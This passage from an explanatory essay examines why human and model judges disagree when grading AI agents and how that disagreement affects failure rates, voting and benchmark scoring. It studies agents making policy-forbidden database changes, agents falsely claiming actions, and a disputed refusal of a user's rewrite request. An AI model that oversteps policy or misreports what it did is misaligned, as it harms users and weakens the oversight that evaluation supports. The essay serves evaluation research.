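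In *SpecEval*, three paid annotators also labeled 60 answers as compliant or not. The kappas for the three pairs of annotators were 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. The paper attributes these low values to most answers being compliant, which is the problem of rare failures again. That may be right, but two of the three pairs still picked out the same failures only about as often as they would by chance. Each annotator agreed with the model judges at least as well as with the other annotators, but that is easy to achieve when the annotators agreed so little with each other.

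### People judging what agents did

Trained judges with more information agree more often, but they still disagree a lot. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studies language-model agents that handle customer service for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. The agents can change the company's database, within limits set by a written policy. Im and a product manager from the same organization independently judged 120 conversations. Both had the policy, the full transcript and a record of every change, and neither saw any automatic verdict.

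| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84% | 0.69 |
| Did it change data when it should, and only then? | 75% | 0.48 |
| Did it comply with the policy? | 65% | 0.32 |

The policy question came out worst, even though both judges were reading the same policy.

Other studies also find that agreement depends on the question. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) stopped agents at a risky moment and had them write their next thought and next action, which three people then labeled. Their labels agreed 89 percent of the time on whether the action was safe (alpha 0.76), but only 64 percent of the time on how far the agent's reasoning had recognized the risk (alpha 0.51). In *AgentBoundary* (2026), raters scoring agents from 0 to 3 gave identical scores 91.5 percent of the time for the riskiness of tool use and 49.6 percent of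 the time for helpfulness. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that people agreed more on whether an agent reached its goal (kappa 0.57) than on whether it went about it properly (kappa 0.45).

Judges seem to agree most when someone has described the danger beforehand. The two annotators for *LPS-Bench* (2026) had safety criteria written for each case, and they agreed on 210 of 216 runs (97 percent). Annotators for *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) had to decide whether an agent had stayed within its stated authority and safety boundaries throughout a run, and pairs of them agreed on 128 of 160. *AURA-Eval* defines a safe action by reference to a written explanation of the risk. The tasks and agents in these studies differ too much for a strict comparison. Still, nobody can write case-specific criteria for an unforeseen situation, so agreement there is probably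 closer to Im's 65 percent than to the 97 percent in *LPS-Bench*.

Model judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *TraceDance* (2026), kappa was 0.40 between a panel of model judges and the human annotators, and 0.31 between the two annotators. *TraceDance* cites this as support for automatic grading. The result supports using the panel in place of one more annotator, but the low agreement between the annotators makes them a weak standard for evaluating the panel.

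### Four reasons for a split verdict

Suppose two nurses watch a clip in which the robot finds a patient on the floor, calls the ward desk and drives on. One accepts this and the other rejects it. There are at least four possible explanations:

- **A mistake.** The second nurse looked away and missed the call.
- **Missing information.** The clip has no sound, so she can't tell whether anyone answered.
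- **An ambiguous standard.** The hospital's rule forbids leaving a patient "without help", and the nurses disagree about whether a call counts as help.
- **Different values.** They agree on all of that, but one thinks a frightened patient shouldn't lie there alone, and the other thinks the blood in the robot's tray is more urgent.

In Im's study, an airline's agent canceled a reservation at a customer's request, although the policy didn't allow it. The conversation was polite and ended smoothly, and a model judge, GPT-4.1 mini, passed it. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes like this one, and the judge passed all 11. Running the judge again wouldn't have exposed the problem, because it gave the same verdict twice in 98 percent of 2,160 conversations. It agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56 percent.

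Missing information caused a different failure in the same study. Im tested an automatic checker that reviewed each database change before it happened. The checker received only the first 800 characters of each message, and most of the shop's database results were longer than that. In the cases Im traced, this cutoff had removed facts such as an order's status or the proof of a customer's identity, so the checker rejected valid requests.

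The homeschool curriculum shows an ambiguous standard, and Im's annotators ran into another when they had to decide whether an agent that breaks the policy and then corrects itself before the conversation ends has complied. A badly worded standard can also lead judges to agree on the wrong verdict, which a study that only counted disagreements would miss. One statement in OpenAI's specification told models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only a disclaimer and generic advice. *SpecEval* tested this statement with a user whose friend lay unconscious beside a pool, waiting for an ambulance. Three models explained how to perform CPR, and every judge marked them non-compliant. *SpecEval* attributes the error to the wording and to judges who applied it literally.

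One disagreement over values involved a user who wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen Z slang and emojis to share with friends, which the model refused to do. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the refusal compliant because the specification lets a model push back on requests that run against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it non-compliant because the account was the user's to transform. Zhang and colleagues describe this partly as a problem of interpretation, and the specification could certainly be clearer, but neither judge had misread the request or lacked a fact. They disagreed about whether respect for the testimony outweighs the user's freedom to do as they like with it. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that facts can't settle such conflicts because people partly disagree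 about which facts matter.

A "fail" alone doesn't show which of these explanations applies. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) therefore has judges record task success, policy compliance, visible risk and their own uncertainty separately, and treats a split verdict as a sign that the test item or the instructions may need repair. Reynolds has tried this on only 18 test items, but the method is easy to copy. The hospital could ask each nurse which rule she applied and what she saw the robot do.

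### What better instructions can change

Better evidence doesn't always resolve disagreements caused by mistakes or missing information. In Im's tests, GPT-4.1 mini still passed all 11 forbidden changes when given the whole policy and the untrimmed transcript. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger judge, passed six of them without the policy and caught all 11 with it. But with the policy it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human annotators had found entirely correct, up from 11 without it.

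A trivial program did better on this fault. It checked only whether the task called for a database change and whether one had happened, and it caught all 11. But someone has to specify in advance which tasks call for a change, and the program can't detect when an expected change is the wrong one.

Discussion can clear up an ambiguity and still leave judges far from agreeing on what counts as a violation. After their poor result on policy compliance, Im's annotators met once and settled the question about self-correction by deciding that an agent complies if the final state of affairs does. They then separately judged all 120 conversations again. Raw agreement rose from 65 to 74 percent, but kappa went from 0.32 to 0.31. The new rule was more forgiving, so both annotators said "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49 to 63 percent. Im's figures imply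 that both now found a violation in 13 conversations, while only one did in another 31.

They eventually settled every remaining dispute, on this and the other two questions, by going through the evidence together. So two colleagues can nearly always agree on a verdict, but a third person might have reached a different one.

Clearer definitions may do more to raise agreement when the thing being judged is simpler. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) had two coders score what AI benchmarks measure. After a pilot on two benchmarks, the researchers tightened two ambiguous definitions, and the coders then scored the rest. Agreement was 92 percent, with a kappa of 0.85. But there is no kappa from before the change, so we can't tell how much the tighter definitions helped, and reading a benchmark's documentation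 is easier than judging an agent's conduct.

Rewriting instructions for model judges risks making them agree more with each other without bringing them closer to human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five model judges score news summaries, medical conversations and everyday dialogue. They found the clauses in the scoring instructions that split the judges most and had another model clarify them. On the summaries, agreement among the judges, measured by alpha, rose by 0.07, clearly more than when the same model rewrote other clauses. Agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On the other two sets, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement that Han and Kim had set beforehand.

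Model judges may also ignore the new wording. Reynolds cites work by Alloula and colleagues, who gave judges altered definitions of safety. Faithfully applying these definitions should have changed more than 15 percent of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5 percent. They followed the definitions more than twice as well when the researchers presented the task as neutral classification, which suggests that the judges had understood the definitions but their safety training interfered with applying them.

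Explanations don't settle some disagreements, even among human judges. The annotators in *The Art of Building Verifiers* reconsidered their verdicts after reading an automatic verifier's scores and reasoning. Disputes about whether the agent had reached its goal fell from 21 to 18, while disputes about whether it had gone about the task properly stayed at 28.

Rewording can hide a difference in values but can't remove it. Suppose the hospital added a rule that the robot must stay with a patient until someone arrives. Both nurses would then reject the clip in which it drives on, and their kappa would go up. But the nurse who worries about the blood would still think the rule was wrong, and she might well be right if a surgeon were waiting for it.

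## Does disagreement between oracles undermine testing?

Suppose the hospital tells its board that the robot behaved acceptably in 94 percent of test runs. If one nurse judged those runs, and a stricter colleague would have passed only 80 percent, the figure depends as much on the nurse as on the robot, and whoever chooses the judge can largely determine the result. In Zhang and colleagues' study of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, changing how the judges' verdicts were combined made one failure rate five times as high.

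When judges disagree about an agent's behavior, testers usually correct for each judge's known errors or take a vote. Both methods assume there is a right answer that the judges sometimes miss. But if two nurses disagree because they care about different things, neither has made an error, and asking more nurses only shows how many hold each view.

Disagreement between oracles is a serious objection to quoting a pass rate as a plain fact about an agent, but tests have other uses. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay by a teacher of the subject, defines an oracle as a tool that helps you decide whether a program passed. Such a tool can be useful as long as the tester knows how it goes wrong.

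### What a fallible judge does to a failure rate

Assume for now that every run has a right verdict. Let θ be the true failure rate, *c* the share of real failures that the judge flags, and *f* the share of acceptable runs that the judge flags by mistake. Then

observed failure rate = θ·c + (1 − θ)·f.

Suppose the robot fails in 1 percent of runs, and the judge catches 90 percent of failures and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of acceptable runs. In 10,000 runs, we would expect:

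| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The judge classifies about 95 percent of the runs correctly, yet the observed failure rate is 5.85 percent, almost six times the true rate. About 85 percent of the flagged runs are false alarms. If engineers halved the robot's real failures, the observed rate would fall only to 5.43 percent, and the hospital might conclude that the work had no effect.

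The same judge is useful for finding faults. A nurse who reviews the 585 flagged runs will see 90 of the 100 failures without watching the other 9,415.

A judge can also make an agent look better than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in agents that handle transactions. If it raised no false alarms, such a judge would report a true failure rate of 5 percent as about 1 percent.

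If the tester knows *c* and *f*, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

θ = (observed − f) / (c − f).

Here the correction gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, as it should. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They estimate the two error rates from a *calibration set*, a smaller collection of cases that people have also judged.

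The correction works only if *c* is larger than *f*, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. If the two are equal, the judge flags good and bad runs at the same rate, and the formula divides by zero. If they are close, the formula magnifies small errors in the estimates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a gap between *c* and *f* of only about 0.09 when one model judged another model's answers to biology questions. Dividing by 0.09 makes an error about 11 times as large.

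When failures are rare, a small error in estimating the false-alarm rate can greatly distort the corrected failure rate, even with a good judge. Suppose the hospital estimates the false-alarm rate at 4 percent when it is actually 5 percent. The corrected failure rate is then 2.2 percent, more than double the true rate. If the hospital estimates 6 percent instead, the corrected rate is −0.2 percent, which is impossible. To know the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, people would have to judge about 1,800 acceptable runs.

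At that point the hospital may not need the model judge's count. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, having people judge a random sample of runs and counting the failures would give an estimate about 2.6 times as precise as using the same sample to calibrate this judge. The correction works best when failures and successes are about equally common. None of the seven model judges that Lee and colleagues examined was accurate enough to beat direct human evaluation on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, though one was on an easier set of questions.

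Comparing two agents adds the assumption that the judge makes errors at the same rate for both. Suppose a second robot also fails in 1 percent of runs, but it moves oddly, so the judge raises false alarms on 8 percent of its acceptable runs. Its observed failure rate is 8.8 percent. If the hospital corrects this with the error rates it measured on the first robot, it estimates a failure rate of 4.5 percent and rejects a robot that is just as good. In Fiedler's biology case, sharing one calibration between two models gave a confident result in favor of the wrong model. The obvious remedy is to calibrate separately for each agent, which requires more human judgments.

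All of these calculations also need human verdicts to stand in for the truth. Lee and colleagues assume in a footnote that people either don't disagree or have settled their disagreements by some agreed procedure. If people still disagree, the formula can convert a model's verdicts into an estimate of one nurse's verdicts, but it provides no way to decide which nurse's verdicts to estimate.

### Voting and shared mistakes

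Where there is a right answer, a vote can remove many errors. Suppose three judges each err on 10 percent of runs, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

When three judges err independently, majority voting cuts the error rate from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. If half of each judge's errors come from a shared blind spot, such as a patient hidden under a blanket, all three judges are wrong together on 5 percent of runs, and the vote's error rate is about 5.8 percent. If they share all their errors, the vote's error rate stays at 10 percent.

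The classic evidence on independence comes from efforts to make software reliable by running several versions of a program and taking a vote. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students at two universities each wrote a version of the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

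Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently, and eight programs failed on each of two inputs.

Many of the shared faults came from misunderstanding the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked only one of these cases. All the common faults that the researchers examined early on appeared in programs from both universities, so different teaching hadn't prevented them.

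Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs and didn't make voting worthless. The result still annoyed some advocates of the method, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared faults to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard, whereas Knight and Leveson hadn't blamed the specification for theirs. Voting still reduced failures substantially, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

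Model judges share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pairs of answers and asked which was better. On a general set of 400 pairs, each judge was right about 92 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, voting would raise that to about 98 percent, but the three reached only 93.3 percent. They all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independence predicts, even though different companies built them. On 300 pairs about safety, the vote was right 68 percent of the time, less often than the average judge (71 percent).

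A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel of *n* is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For these three judges ρ was 0.56 on the general set, so the panel was worth 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges.

Larger panels do little better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel was worth about two independent judges and was no better than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would almost never be wrong together. (Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the truth and deliberately included sentences that had divided them, so some of these "errors" may be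 reasonable minority opinions.)

Asking the same model several times is weaker still. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested whether judges would notice an invented sentence at the end of an agent's reply, such as a claim to have canceled a subscription that didn't exist. Taking the majority of three verdicts from the same model tripled the cost without a measurable gain. The majority vote missed 42 of the invented sentences. None of the three verdicts flagged the reply in 32 of those cases, and only one did in the other 10.

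It is better to choose judges that are likely to miss different things. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones, the panel's effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8 on the general set, and its vote improved slightly. In the hospital case, a panel made up of a nurse, a porter and an automatic record of the robot's calls would probably be better than three nurses watching the same silent video.

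### An oracle with nobody to disagree with

Some testers avoid disagreement between judges by using a program that compares the final state of a database with the correct state. The program always returns the same verdict on the same data, but that verdict can still be wrong.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) examined 4,320 runs of four agents on τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. To score a run, the benchmark's code records the database as the agent left it, resets it, carries out the reference solution and compares the two results. This comparison gives the right verdict, but the code never restores the agent's version of the database.

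Chen's *harness*, the software that runs the tests, scored each run separately after the session had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the code compared that solution with itself. An agent that changed nothing and said goodbye could pass the database check. The fault came from combining two pieces of software that each looked reasonable alone. It didn't affect the benchmark's own runner, which uses only the first verdict.

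The fault had raised the overall success rate from 65.5 to 94.3 percent, and by more for some agents than for others:

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

After the correction, the first-place agent dropped to third. The gap between the top two agents is too small to be reliable in either set of scores, but the corrected scores put both leading Qwen models clearly ahead of DeepSeek's.

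Chen's method is to test the oracle as if it were any other program. Five checks look for side effects of scoring:

- Scoring a run must leave the database unchanged.
- Scoring it twice must give the same verdict.
- The order in which runs are scored must not matter.
- If the scorer crashes, it must restore the database and report the error.
- When a session ends, the database must stay as the agent left it.

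Three more checks use runs whose correct verdict is known. A run that accomplishes nothing must fail. The reference solution must pass, and so must a reply that spells a required answer in another accepted way.

The database check at the end of a session exposes the fault without human judgment. Chen then corrected the scores by replaying each agent's recorded actions on a clean database. This changed 1,244 runs from pass to fail and none from fail to pass.

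Chen planted faults in three scorers to find out what else the checks would catch. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faults that detectably changed a scorer's behavior. They missed the same fault in each scorer, one where the code suppressed its own crash. Chen invented these faults, so the result doesn't show how many unknown faults the checks would find. The checks also didn't transfer to a second benchmark that lacked the access they needed.

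The hospital can use the known-answer checks on its nurses as well as its software. It could mix in a clip of the robot driving over a dummy's arm and another of an ordinary delivery. If a judge passes the first or fails the second, the hospital needs to look into that error before treating the judge's disagreements as differences in values. These checks won't help with the contested clips, which have no known answer.

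### Ways to report a contested result

When oracles disagree, testers can report the score as a range. Gao and Zhou (2026), whose audit Chen describes, mark each record as a pass, a fail or unknown. With *P* passes and *U* unknowns among *N* records, the score lies between P/N and (P + U)/N. For example, if two nurses judge 1,000 runs and both accept 930, both reject 20 and they split on 50, the hospital can count the splits as unknown and report that between 93 and 98 percent of runs were acceptable.

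Reporting a range takes little effort and doesn't hide the disagreement, but the range may be too wide to settle anything. If a single objection makes a run contested, adding judges can widen the range but never narrow it. The range also rests on the assumption that every agreed verdict is correct. If both nurses overlooked the patient under the blanket, the true figure could lie outside the range.

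Reynolds's safety benchmark lets judges leave an item undecided, so they don't have to turn a doubt into a yes or a no. This keeps guesses out of the score, but it also gives judges an easy way to avoid hard cases, and somebody still has to decide what the robot should do in them. If the hospital drops the 50 split runs, it can also misleadingly report 930 out of 950, or 98 percent, which presents the top of the range as a single result. The number of undecided runs therefore has to appear beside the score.

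The hospital could test only clear cases, discarding any situation without an obvious right response, as Knott and colleagues did with their cooking game. The remaining verdicts would be reliable, and a failure on one of them would be hard to excuse, but the hospital would learn nothing about the situations people disagree about.

A hospital choosing between two robots can compare them under each judge. If every judge prefers robot A to robot B, the hospital can choose A without deciding which judge is right. Even a judge who is too strict can rank agents well. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 ways of judging agents that operate phones. More accurate judges generally ranked the agents more as people did, and the success rates assigned by the best judge closely followed those assigned by people across 24 agents.

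A ranking doesn't show whether the winner is good enough to use, though, and a few changed verdicts can erase a small difference. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), changing 7 of 600 verdicts was enough to erase one measured difference between two conditions, while another would have taken 50. It would be sensible to publish the number of changes needed with any comparison. The ranking can also be wrong under every judge if they all make the same error about one agent.

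A split verdict may show that a rule needs rewriting, as Reynolds argues. Ron and colleagues' result is a reason to look for ambiguity even where nobody disagrees, because an unclear specification can lead everyone to the same mistake. Rewriting a rule takes time, and new scores can't be compared with old ones unless the judges go through the old runs again. The hospital should also try the new rule on fresh clips, since the nurses will remember what they decided about the old ones. If the dispute is about values, someone with the authority to choose has to settle it.

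### Which uses survive

The objection is strongest when a developer quotes one failure rate and the judges disagree about values. Other combinations hold up better:

| Source of disagreement | Finding faults | Comparing two agents | Quoting a failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional mistakes | Yes, if someone reviews the flagged runs | Yes, with enough runs | Yes, after correction or a vote |
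| One judge is always stricter | Yes | Usually, if the same judge sees both | Only with the judge's standard stated |
| Missing information | Only faults that the record shows | Only if the gap affects both equally | Not until the record is complete |
| An ambiguous rule | Yes, including faults in the rule | If one agent wins on every reading | One figure for each reading |
| Different values | Yes, as cases for someone to decide | If one agent wins by every standard | One figure for each standard |

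Disagreement between oracles affects the decision to release an agent when their estimates of its failure rate fall on opposite sides of the acceptable limit. Suppose the hospital will accept a robot that fails in at most 1 percent of runs. If the most lenient nurse puts the rate at 0.2 percent and the strictest at 0.7 percent, their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the figures are 0.2 and 6 percent, the hospital has to choose whose standard to apply before it can use the test to decide.

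The hospital can also make a narrower claim. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that they don't support broad claims about how such agents will behave in use. They think narrower claims, about a bounded task or a rule that software can enforce, can still be supported as the methods mature. The hospital may be unable to show that its robot "behaves acceptably around patients", but it could use the call log, without asking the nurses, to show that the robot called the ward desk in each of 3,000 runs with a volunteer lying in plain view.

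The nurses may never agree on whether a robot carrying urgent blood should drive on after calling for help. But both would reject a robot that drove around the patient and called nobody, so a test that used either nurse as the judge would still catch the worst fault.
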